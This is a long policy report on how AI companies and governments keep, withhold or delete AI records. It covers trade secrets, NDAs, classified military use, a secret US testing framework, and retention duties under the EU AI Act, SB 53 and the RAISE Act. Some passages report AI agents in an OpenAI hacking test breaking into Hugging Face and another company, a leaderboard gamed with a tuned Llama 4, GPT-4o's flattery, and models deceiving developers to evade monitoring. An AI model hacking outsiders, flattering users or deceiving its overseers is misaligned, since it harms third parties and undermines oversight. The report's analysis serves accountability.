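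The lawsuit could reach records that the earlier accounts left out. If it gets past OpenAI's early objections, the state's lawyers can normally demand relevant documents and question employees under oath. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) quotes Bonta calling the attack "entirely foreseeable", so he has good reason to ask what OpenAI's staff knew beforehand. He could ask about the alert of 27 June, the reasons for letting the test continue and any messages to managers. The state could also seek the saved data from the first message board and the transcripts from after 13 July. Unlike Raw Story and AlterNet, the state is suing on behalf of the public and does not have to show that it suffered a private injury.

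Another 15 states have formed a coalition to demand transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. A public demand has less force than a court order, but any of these states could bring its own case.

OpenAI could still keep some evidence from the state. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike both to check its findings and to help its outside lawyers, so it may argue that some of CrowdStrike's work is privileged. American courts have disagreed about whether such work is privileged after other data breaches. A judge could also require the state's lawyers to keep technical records secret as a condition of seeing them, and the two sides could settle before a trial. Bonta's office might then learn why nobody stopped the test on 27 June but not be allowed to tell the public.

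## AI records that exist but outsiders cannot read

California's lawyers may get access to OpenAI's records, but most people who want an AI company's records will get less. The company can call a record a trade secret, forbid the people who have seen it to discuss it, or publish only the parts it likes. If a government uses or tests the model, officials can classify the results. In each case the record still exists unless the holder discards it.

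### Trade secrets and confidentiality agreements

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The owner does not have to register it, and the legal protection lasts as long as the information stays secret. An AI developer can plausibly claim this protection for its training data, training settings and many of its test results. Legal privilege, which OpenAI claimed in the copyright case, covers much less.

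Lawmakers often write exceptions for trade secrets into disclosure laws. When several American states were considering bills that would make developers publish their safety plans, an article in Lawfare pointed out that the exceptions would let a company black out information critical to safety. The article added that protecting trade secrets without qualification could make a stricter law harder to defend later. American law treats trade secrets as property, so a company can challenge a law that forces it to reveal one if it reasonably expected to keep it secret, and a statute with unqualified protection encourages that expectation.

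xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, asked a judge to suspend a California law that requires developers to describe their training data. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), the judge refused, partly because consumers could use the information to assess a model's quality. The judge did not decide whether the law is valid, and xAI appealed.

Companies can also restrict what their staff say. A confidentiality agreement forbids an employee to reveal information, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even if it is based on public facts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement and believed this had cost him shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's net worth, according to AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers. News outlets valued the shares at $1.7 million to $2 million. OpenAI dropped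 the terms after press reports and said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares. But Kokotajlo was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining, so he could criticise the company but was not free to describe the records behind his criticism.

Whistleblower laws protect some disclosures. In *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, the Institute for Law and AI, a research group, warned that a company can use a broad nondisclosure agreement to defeat such a law unless the law makes these agreements unenforceable. An employee who can safely report a danger to a regulator may still have no right to give the same document to a journalist or an injured person.

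### Four ways of controlling evidence of harm

In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, Ezell and Bucknall (2025) drew on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to identify four ways a company can keep evidence of risk from others. It can influence what research is done and how, control who sees the results, shape how far people trust the evidence, or avoid acknowledging the risk. Well-known cases from these industries illustrate each one.

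From 1954, American tobacco companies influenced research through a joint committee, which paid for a great deal of work on causes of disease other than smoking. Drug and chemical companies controlled who saw their results. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline, alleging that it had published only one of at least five studies of an antidepressant in children and teenagers. The company settled and agreed to post summaries of its trials online. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $16.5 million to settle allegations that it had withheld information about a chemical used to make Teflon, including evidence from 1981 that the chemical had passed from a pregnant worker to her baby.

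A tobacco executive described the third method in a 1969 memo, writing that "Doubt is our product". A company that uses this method doesn't need to hide a study if it can persuade people that the science is unsettled. Tobacco companies also refused to acknowledge what they knew. In 1994 the heads of seven of them told Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive, although a lawyer at one of the companies had written in 1963 that it was.

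Outsiders know about these cases because the internal documents survived. *Corporate Vectors of Chronic Disease* (2026), an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, draws on documents that litigants and whistleblowers obtained from several industries. Researchers can now search large public archives of these documents, and *INDRA* (2026) describes an AI tool for doing so. But *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) notes that tobacco and asbestos companies had concealed or obscured the harm their products caused for decades. Many of the people who might have used the files died before the public could read them.

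### What AI companies have done, and what critics fear

The best-documented practices at AI companies, such as OpenAI's departure agreement, concern who may speak and what they publish. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades developers on safety, reported that Meta was actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and that this undermined its otherwise reasonable whistleblowing policy. Google told some of its scientists in 2020 to "strike a positive tone" in papers on AI, according to a Reuters report cited in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), which compares large technology companies with the tobacco industry.

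Selective publication can mislead people even when every published number is correct. In 2025 Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 model on a popular leaderboard, where users voted on its answers, but released a different version for download. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* uses this case to show why company evidence needs checking. Outsiders discovered the difference fairly quickly because they could run the released model themselves. They cannot check a test that a company ran on an unreleased model and did not report.

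Ezell and Bucknall's other concerns are mostly warnings. They write that developers "may have incentives" to prevent, conceal or distort evidence of risk. For example, a developer could avoid running a test it expected its model to fail, or have its lawyers direct sensitive research so that legal privilege would cover the results. Nobody has publicly shown that a developer of general-purpose AI models hid a known health danger the way DuPont allegedly did. But the industry is young, and the tobacco companies' conduct would not have been visible after a few years either.

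Developers sometimes have good reasons to keep safety research private, which also makes their silence hard to interpret. Outsiders may not know that a withheld result exists. *On closed-door AI safety research* accepts that a laboratory should withhold a result that would help someone cause harm, but asks for better ways to distinguish justified withholding from hoarding.

Ezell and Bucknall set out seven kinds of policy response, including limiting confidentiality protections, moving risk assessments outside the company and protecting whistleblowers. Another option, expanding legal privileges, would give companies more secrecy. It could still be useful if staff avoid writing down their worries because an opposing lawyer might read them, since privilege could encourage them to keep a record. But it would disadvantage an injured person who later needed that record.

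### AI models on classified networks

A developer can waive its own trade secrets but cannot declassify a government's records, which matters more as armed forces adopt commercial models. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models already in use at American national-security agencies and available only to people working in classified environments. The Pentagon has since given its staff Google's Gemini through a site called GenAI.mil. It has also agreed to put models from OpenAI, SpaceX, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle on classified networks, according to Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership’s Records* (2026).

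Classified networks are separate from the public internet, so a developer does not automatically receive the inference logs of a model running on one. Reading them normally requires a security clearance and an official need to know. Some of a developer's employees may have clearances, but the public does not know which logs, if any, the military contracts allow them to see.

An American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026 reportedly killed about 120 children. The Pentagon's targeting platform included Claude. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Claude's developer, Anthropic, said he did not know what part Claude had played. According to the Future of Life Institute, he still maintained that this use of Claude "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision.

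Claude might have suggested the target, summarised intelligence about the area or done nothing connected with the strike. Without the logs, Amodei could rely only on what he knew of the military's general procedures. It is not publicly known whether he had asked for the logs and been refused. The families of the dead have little chance of learning what Claude contributed if the company that built it cannot say.

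Other records of the military's dealings with Anthropic have become public. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restriction, and a court released emails between Amodei and a Pentagon official showing that the two sides had fallen out over limits on military use (Constantin, *Anthropic*, July 2026). But those emails concerned a contract, and in a lawsuit about a strike the government could claim the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security.

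The Supreme Court recognised the state secrets privilege in 1953, in a case brought by the widows of three civilians killed when a bomber crashed during a test of secret equipment. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, and the justices accepted the refusal without reading the report. The widows then settled for less than the trial judge had awarded them. The report became public about half a century later. It described poor maintenance and revealed almost nothing about the equipment.

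Journalists have also asked for less sensitive records of military AI use. On 31 July 2026 The War Horse, a non-profit news organisation, requested records of how Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and other senior officials use AI tools. The department missed the legal deadline, and Democracy Defenders Fund sued on the organisation's behalf in September. Some of the prompts could be classified, but there is no obvious reason to classify a prompt to shorten a speech.

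### When classified AI records might open

Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order that governs American classification, normally requires an official who classifies a record to set a date or event for its release. Records with permanent historical value become public automatically after 25 years unless an exemption applies, and some exemptions last 50 years or more. The order also forbids officials to classify information to hide a crime or avoid embarrassment, though outsiders can seldom check whether they have obeyed.

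The 25-year rule helps only if someone keeps the record that long. If a retention schedule treats the logs of a military AI system as temporary, staff could lawfully delete them before they were due for release. The CIA's cables on the 1953 coup in Iran were lost before historians could read them. Even if AI logs survive, a historian in 2051 may also need the model's weights to study why it gave a particular answer.

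There is no public evidence that anyone has destroyed classified AI records. That is only weak reassurance, because the records schedules and destruction certificates may themselves be classified, as most of the CIA's schedules once were. But it would be wrong to treat the Minab logs, for instance, as lost, because they may be intact on a government server.

### The unpublished testing framework

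Governments also create secret records when they test models. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to develop a voluntary framework for developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. Under the order, the process for deciding which models were covered could be classified, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, and that the finished document was supposed to set nondisclosure requirements. The companies therefore had access to rules that were withheld from the public.

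Officials finished the framework by 1 August but did not publish it. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, because developers who had seen the test could train models to pass it, but he saw no good reason "to hide how the program works".

Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, requested the framework and related documents under the US Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. The group's account of the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), argued that the executive branch was choosing, without oversight, which companies could release products and which customers could use them. The government soon produced 132 pages, but they revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly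 revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

The two sides then agreed on a narrower request. On 30 October the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal in early November.

The reply did include an index of the withheld records, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises. The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. A draft executive order from May, also seven pages long, discusses the legal authority for the programme. The other 28 records are messages, nearly all emails, telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release. The government said that the names came from confidential customer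 lists. Its reasons for withholding the records included national security, commercial confidentiality and the privacy of official deliberations.

The national-security claim is the hardest to assess. It applies only to properly classified information, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in early August only the framework's benchmarks and thresholds were classified, not the framework itself. Officials may have classified the document later, which the 2009 order allows under stricter conditions once someone has requested it. They may also have withheld only certain passages on this ground. No court had ruled on the claim when Bot Mutiny described it.

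Protect Democracy knows how many records it is missing, when officials wrote them and why it cannot read them, which is more than historians know about British Guiana's files. The Freedom of Information Act does not apply to private companies, so a developer that tests its own model does not have to give the public the results or an index of them. It is also unclear whether a developer is allowed to publish what the government finds in its model.

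### The case for secrecy and its limits

Developers have strong reasons to protect some records. A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's monitoring and train away its refusals. A detailed report on how testers got a model to help with a biological weapon could teach someone else to do it. If competitors could freely read a developer's training methods, they could save a great deal of money, and developers would have less reason to pay for the research. Governments have a similar interest in hiding a method that still works, as Britain did with the codebreaking at Bletchley Park.

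These arguments apply to only some of what the records contain. Publishing a model's full weights is dangerous, but publishing the date a manager approved its release, or the fact that a test took place, is not. A company can often describe a dangerous result without giving the steps that produced it. Competitive harm also fades as methods become outdated, so a developer could promise to open some records after a few years. Few of these reasons would justify hiding a transcript from the owner of a computer that an AI agent had attacked, at least once the developer had removed other people's data.

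Giving outsiders access creates some risk of leaks, and how much depends on what they see. Suppose everyone with access to a file has the same small chance of leaking it. If 1,000 employees can already read a set of release memos, five outside auditors raise the risk by about 0.5 per cent. If only 20 people have access to the weights, the same five auditors raise it by about 25 per cent.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) discusses several ways to reduce this risk. A company can give reviewers different levels of access, limit how long they have it and how much they can extract, or make them work in a "clean room", a controlled environment for examining sensitive material. The paper covers internal auditors, who report to a company's board, and the public has no right to hear about any serious problem they find.

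### What outside auditors could see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts regularly audit the companies building the most capable models. The auditors would check whether each company's safety and security claims were true and whether its practices met relevant standards. They would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots. They would also examine models used only inside the company, which customers and academic researchers never see.

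The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify:

- Level 1 matches the best current practice. Auditors mostly assess a particular system and rely heavily on what the company tells them.
- Level 2 requires more non-public information and less reliance on company statements, and covers risks across the whole organisation.
- Level 3 would test more of the assumptions that auditors take for granted at the lower levels.
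- Level 4 would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider the top two levels infeasible for now, so for the next few years even a successful audit would not rule out that a company had hidden something important.

Depending on the level, auditors could examine a model's internal workings, its training process, how the company divided its computing power, and its governance records. They could also interview staff. Access to governance records would go beyond what METR's investigators had at OpenAI, and auditors could learn from them who received a warning and what they decided. For the most sensitive material, a few team members might read documents on the company's premises under a strict nondisclosure agreement, or an AI system might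 summarise files that no outsider could read directly.

The public would see much less than the auditors, who could publish a summary or a redacted report and give the full version to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. People normally rely on financial audits this way, since few investors ever see a company's invoices. But an audit summary provides only general assurance, such as a finding that a company's incident procedures are adequate, while a victim usually needs evidence about a particular event, such as one transcript from one day in July.

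An auditor paid by the company may also be reluctant to criticise it. Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosing financial ties, requiring waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and researching other ways to pay auditors. They also want a supervisory body modelled on the one Congress created for American accounting firms in 2002, after the Enron scandal. The same law led to a rule that accountants must keep their audit papers for seven years. If AI auditors had to do the same, their files could preserve independent copies of evidence that the developer later deleted. The rule would have to bind auditors as well as developers, because Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, shredded its own Enron records.

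### How much developers disclose

For the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, seven experts graded nine companies on information sharing, using evidence gathered up to 3 June, before the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, and Meta a D+. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and xAI received a D, and DeepSeek and Mistral a D−.

The grades give a rough idea of a company's general openness but are a poor guide to whether outsiders could investigate an incident. The ten indicators include whether a company publishes its models' standing instructions and reports serious incidents, but also its position on AI regulation and whether it endorsed a public statement on superintelligence. A company could score well by publishing many documents about how its models should behave while withholding every transcript of what they did.

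*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents with the filings of the companies involved. In 852 cases, or 45 per cent, the company had already disclosed that type of risk in the filing in force when the incident began. In another 99 cases the company disclosed it only afterwards, and in the remaining 950 it did not disclose it at all. A missing warning does not prove concealment, since a company may have failed to foresee the problem. The sample excludes incidents in which nobody could identify the company, which are common when criminals misuse AI.

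When companies disclosed the type of risk, they often described it as a danger to themselves. Among 383 such incidents involving the safety of AI systems, the filings for 245 mentioned only harm to the company, such as fines or lost revenue. This is partly because companies write filings for investors, but it means the filings often omit the people whom an AI system might injure.

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that when a chatbot's medical advice hurts someone, no record exists outside the platform and users have no channel for reporting the harm. A patient may in fact have saved the conversation, but a doctor who treats the patient has no reason to ask for it, and no health agency collects such conversations the way it collects reports of drug side effects.

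Regulators do not hear about every incident. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. According to the Institute for Law and AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and has not said whether it reported a breach in Australia. The institute thinks uncertainty about what counts as a serious incident may partly explain this.

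## Legal duties to keep AI records

Incident reports usually give regulators a summary, which they can check only if the company has kept the evidence behind it. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require AI developers to write a good deal about safety, but contain few rules about keeping raw records. Under the EU's rules for high-risk systems, a company must keep a system's documentation for ten years, but may delete the logs of its activity after six months. As of December 2026, neither rule had taken effect.

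### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include software for choosing job applicants or assessing credit, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices. Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*, part of its online guide to the Act. The logs should help people spot risks and monitor the system in use. The article lists what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification systems, such as software that looks for wanted people in a crowd. Their logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and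 who verified the result.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Data-protection law can override this minimum, so a company may sometimes have to delete logs sooner.

Many companies build their systems on another developer's model and don't control all the records. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked on this problem with a bank's software and compliance staff. A company that provides a recruitment tool must comply with the Act, but it may be unable to get the technical information it needs from the model's developer. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on what the developer will supply.

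The ten-year rule covers a system's technical documentation, papers about quality management, and the decisions of any outside body that assessed it, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping* sets out. The technical documentation includes test reports that the responsible staff have dated and signed, so an investigator could learn who vouched for a test. But the provider only has to make these papers available to national authorities. The ten years start when the system goes on the market, so a provider could discard the papers while customers were still using the system.

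In July 2026 the EU postponed all these duties, saying that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It left the retention periods unchanged. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, had also found the standards unfinished and proposed their own checks for each duty. One check is whether a system's logs reveal tampering, though Article 12 does not explicitly require this.

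Some systems may be exempt for longer. If a company first sells a recruitment system in November 2027, it can continue selling the same model without keeping logs unless it significantly changes the design. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) gives the deadlines as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other cases. The definition of a serious incident covers harm that has happened, not near misses. The provider must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This restriction is the closest the Act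 comes to an automatic duty to preserve evidence after an incident, but it covers the system and does not mention the logs.

The EU did not postpone the reporting rule. But the provisions that determine which systems are high-risk will not apply until December 2027, so the rule probably has little practical effect yet.

### General-purpose models and the EU's code of practice

Different rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These rules have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Developers must keep up-to-date documentation of how they trained and tested a model, including the reasons for their main design choices, and give this documentation to the AI Office on request. Developers of the most powerful models must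 also document and report serious incidents.

These articles set no period for which the developer must keep its documentation. But a developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative there, who keeps a copy for ten years after the model goes on the market. This second copy, in another country, makes accidental loss less likely, though the representative works for the developer and so is not independent.

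Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, promise to keep their model documentation and descriptions of their safety evaluations for ten years after a model's release. They also promise to keep track of key decisions about severe risks, and to keep information about serious incidents for at least five years. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

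The code is voluntary. Developers can rely on it to help show that they comply with the Act, but the Official Journal of the European Union describes such codes as having "limited legal effect", and signing one does not create a legal presumption of compliance.

The 2026 amendments also let the AI Office order a company to keep all the data and documents the office considers necessary for checking compliance with the Act, a power similar to a court's preservation order. This power covers most products, such as ChatGPT, whose maker also developed the underlying model, and AI built into very large online platforms. A company that disobeys risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Inspectors can also enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff, but several leading developers keep their main offices and many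 of their records in the United States.

Anyone can complain to the authorities about a breach of the Act. But in an AI Office investigation, the amendments give only the company under investigation a right to see the file, and the person who complained has to rely on the published decision. National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, can obtain documents through the regulators, but journalists and injured people have no similar right. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, so European armed forces could use an AI targeting system without the Act requiring them to keep any logs.

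### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers "frontier developers", companies that train models with computing power above a very high threshold. They must publish a report on each new frontier model, and the largest must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They may black out trade secrets and security details, but must keep the original text for five years. The attorney general could compare the two versions if the state sued, but the public could not.

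A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
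- A catastrophic risk causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour.

The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, as far as is known, and was not a catastrophe on the scale the law describes, so probably only the fourth kind of incident could cover it. OpenAI could argue that the agents were taking a test of hacking ability, but the test was not designed to make them deceive the company. Whether their conduct materially increased catastrophic risk is also debatable. An AI agent can therefore break into another company without clearly triggering a duty to report it. If the developer reports an incident, the state's public-records law exempts the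 report from disclosure, though the emergency office will publish an anonymised annual summary.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for someone else to repeat them, and to keep those records for as long as a model was deployed, plus five years. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it, and the final text closely follows California's law. It uses the same definition of a critical safety incident but gives developers 72 hours to report one. It appears to omit the rule about test records and to include only a narrower duty, like California's, to keep unredacted text.

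The table summarises the duties as they stood in December 2026.

| Law | Who must keep what | For how long | Who may demand it | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems: event logs they control | At least 6 months | National authorities, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 11 and 18 | Providers of high-risk systems: technical and quality-management documents | 10 years after the system goes on the market | The same authorities | December 2027 or August 2028 |
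| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems: no specific record, but they must report and investigate serious incidents | No period set | The authorities that receive the report | August 2026, with little effect before December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 53 to 55 | Developers of general-purpose models: training and testing documentation and, for the most powerful models, information on serious incidents | No period set for the developer; 10 years for the EU representative's copy of the documentation | AI Office and national authorities | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |
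| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Signatories: model documentation and safety evaluations; incident information | 10 years; at least 5 years for incidents | AI Office | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 75a | Companies under AI Office supervision: whatever the office orders them to retain | As ordered | AI Office | August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers: original text of safety documents they redact | 5 years | Attorney general, when enforcing the law | January 2026 |
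| New York, RAISE Act | Apparently the same as in California | Apparently 5 years | State officials | January 2027 |

### A chat log, an internal transcript and a memo

None of these laws specifically requires a developer to keep an ordinary chat log, a transcript from a model it uses only internally, or the memo approving a training run. Regulators may learn something about all three from other documents, but people outside government would usually have to go to court to get them.

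The six-month minimum does not cover a conversation in which someone asks a general chatbot about a medicine or uses it to plan a fraud, because those uses do not make the chatbot high-risk. An employer that used the chatbot to rank job applicants after December 2027 would have to keep the system's logs for at least six months, but Article 12 requires a record of relevant events, not necessarily the full conversation. European data-protection law lets users request their own chats while the company still has them. A fraud victim has no such right to the fraudster's chats and would normally have to sue or persuade the police to investigate. The company might also delete the log before its duty to preserve evidence for a lawsuit begins.

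Legal duties to keep transcripts are weaker still when the developer has never released the model. The EU's general-purpose rules apply to models on the market. They do not normally cover a model used only for internal work that is not essential to a product and does not affect the rights of people in the EU. SB 53 requires the largest developers to send the emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. But the summary is confidential, and the developer need not keep the transcripts it is based on. Outsiders can read those transcripts only through a lawsuit or an invitation from the developer, like the one OpenAI gave METR.

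A developer planning a very large training run must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the EU's computing threshold. The AI Office can later ask for the technical documentation, which includes the reasons for the main design choices. An approval memo might also show who authorised the run and which warnings they had read, but no law requires the developer to write one. Public-records law would require an American federal agency to document the same decision. If the developer wrote a memo and kept it, an AI Office inspector or a lawyer in a lawsuit might find it.

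### What researchers want companies to keep

Researchers who study AI incidents want companies to keep more records than these laws require. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, starts from the possible causes of an incident and identifies the evidence needed to test each one. The paper borrows this approach from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident through a chain of causes that may begin in management and end with a pilot's mistake.

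Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of AI agent incidents into three groups. The first is how a developer trained and built the agent. The second is the agent's circumstances, such as an ambiguous task, a faulty tool or a web page containing hidden instructions. The third is the agent's own errors in understanding its task, deciding what to do or carrying it out. To tell these apart, investigators need activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about the tools the agent used. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep this material and give it to investigators on request.

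Information about tools is easy to overlook. In one of the paper's examples, a customer-service agent normally looks up a person's past orders before giving advice. Sometimes the order database refuses the request because it has received too many, so the agent gives generic advice. An investigator who rereads the conversation may conclude that the model was careless. The database's record of refused requests would show the real cause, but another company may hold that record and delete it sooner.

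Even complete records may not show what caused a failure. When an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering, the cause was not obvious to the company. It suspected that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together caused the problem. An investigator would therefore need records of every change, including those that seemed harmless at the time.

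Sidhu and colleagues want companies to preserve records about the organisation as well as users' interactions with a system, the agent's actions and any changes to its permissions. The organisational records would cover changes made after release, documented safeguards, the assumptions behind risk assessments, and how staff approve decisions or pass on warnings. These records might have explained why OpenAI's early alerts did not stop its tests before the Hugging Face attack. The paper also proposes monitoring guidelines and a common reporting template, because regulators and incident databases now collect different information, which makes their cases hard to compare.

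They also cite a study of faults in commercial AI cloud services, in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents. The proportion may differ for harm to strangers, but it suggests how much evidence a company could lose if it kept only the logs its software flagged.

### Harms from keeping records

Another drawback of keeping more records, besides the loss of users' privacy, is that people may change how they work when a company records it. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) give this process that name, building on Philip Agre's argument in the 1990s that organisations rearrange human activities so that computers can track them. For example, when employers counted office visits by entry-card swipes, some staff swiped in and soon left. Amazon responded by requiring visits to last at least two hours, which meant recording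 more about each person.

To see whether this happened with records of algorithmic systems, Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people who managed, built or used such systems. They recruited 400 people with software experience through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and selected those who said they had worked with algorithmic systems. The respondents came from 21 countries and worked in fields such as commerce and finance.

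Fifty-eight participants said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them thought the changes were good. Some said colleagues had become more careful about documenting their work. But 23 participants said employees had resisted record-keeping or tried to evade it. One described people changing large amounts of information to meet performance targets, then changing it back after the audit. Forty-seven per cent said their organisation used the records to monitor or improve staff performance. Some said colleagues had become depressed or less active, and one mentioned an "Orwellian feeling".

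These figures show that the problem exists, but they don't reliably show how common it is. Even if the 100 participants had been a random sample, the true share reporting evasion could plausibly be between about 15 and 31 per cent. They were volunteers from a website, most had no more than five years' experience, and they described their colleagues' behaviour, which nobody observed directly for the survey. Organisations also kept most of the records for their own purposes, and only 31 per cent of participants mentioned legal compliance. The survey therefore cannot show how staff at an AI developer would react to a new legal duty.

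If a company must keep its records, staff may raise doubts by telephone instead of in writing. The company could then keep more records overall but fewer of those that later investigators need. The CIA kept no records of how it planned and approved its MKULTRA tests, so a rule against deleting files would not have preserved that information.

Chappidi and colleagues suggest that organisations adopt policies against using these records to monitor workers, consult the people affected and regularly check that the records still describe the work accurately. Some participants also recommended telling people why an organisation collects their data. Data-protection principles favour collecting less data.

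Keeping less data can also remove evidence of harm. In a British case about police face recognition, the police had deleted the images of people whom the system did not recognise, which protected those people's privacy but made it harder to check the system for bias. The EU's minimum for biometric logs could cause the same problem, because it requires the input data only for searches that produced a match. Suppose a system scans 8,000 men and 2,000 women, and wrongly matches ten of each. Each woman was four times as likely to be wrongly matched, but records of the matches alone would show only that the system made the same number of errors for men and women. The police could avoid this problem by testing the system on volunteers who agree to have their images kept.

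For staff decisions, a narrow duty to create a record may work better than a broad duty to keep everything. A law could require a developer to write a short note before each large training run or release, giving the date, the people who approved it, the warnings they considered and their reasons. Staff could still speak freely in most of their messages, and a manager would find it hard to avoid writing the note because the work could not go ahead without it. The manager could still write a vague note, but an investigator would at least know whom to question, and could ask why the manager left out a warning that appeared in the test results.

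## Technical ways to make missing records detectable

A law can require a developer to write a note before each release and keep it for years, but an outsider who later reads the note also needs to know that nobody has rewritten it. The developer can use a hash function to make this checkable while keeping the note secret. The function turns a file of any length into a short number, 32 bytes long for the common function SHA-256. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same number. The developer can publish the number now, as a hash commitment, and the note in ten years. Anyone can then repeat the calculation on the note and check that the numbers match.

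Anthropic already publishes hash commitments for software flaws that Claude finds in other people's programs. On 2 November 2026, its public ledger listed 7,349. Each commits the company to the details of one finding, which it withholds until maintainers have had time to fix the flaw. If Anthropic withdraws an entry, the hash stays on the list. But Anthropic takes the dates from its own records and warns that a date can be earlier than the day it computed the hash. Outsiders can rely on a commitment's date only if someone outside the company received the commitment at the time.

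### Hash chains

If a company publishes only a list of separate hashes on its own website, it can later drop a record and its hash together. A hash chain prevents this by including the previous hash in each new one:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ r_i)

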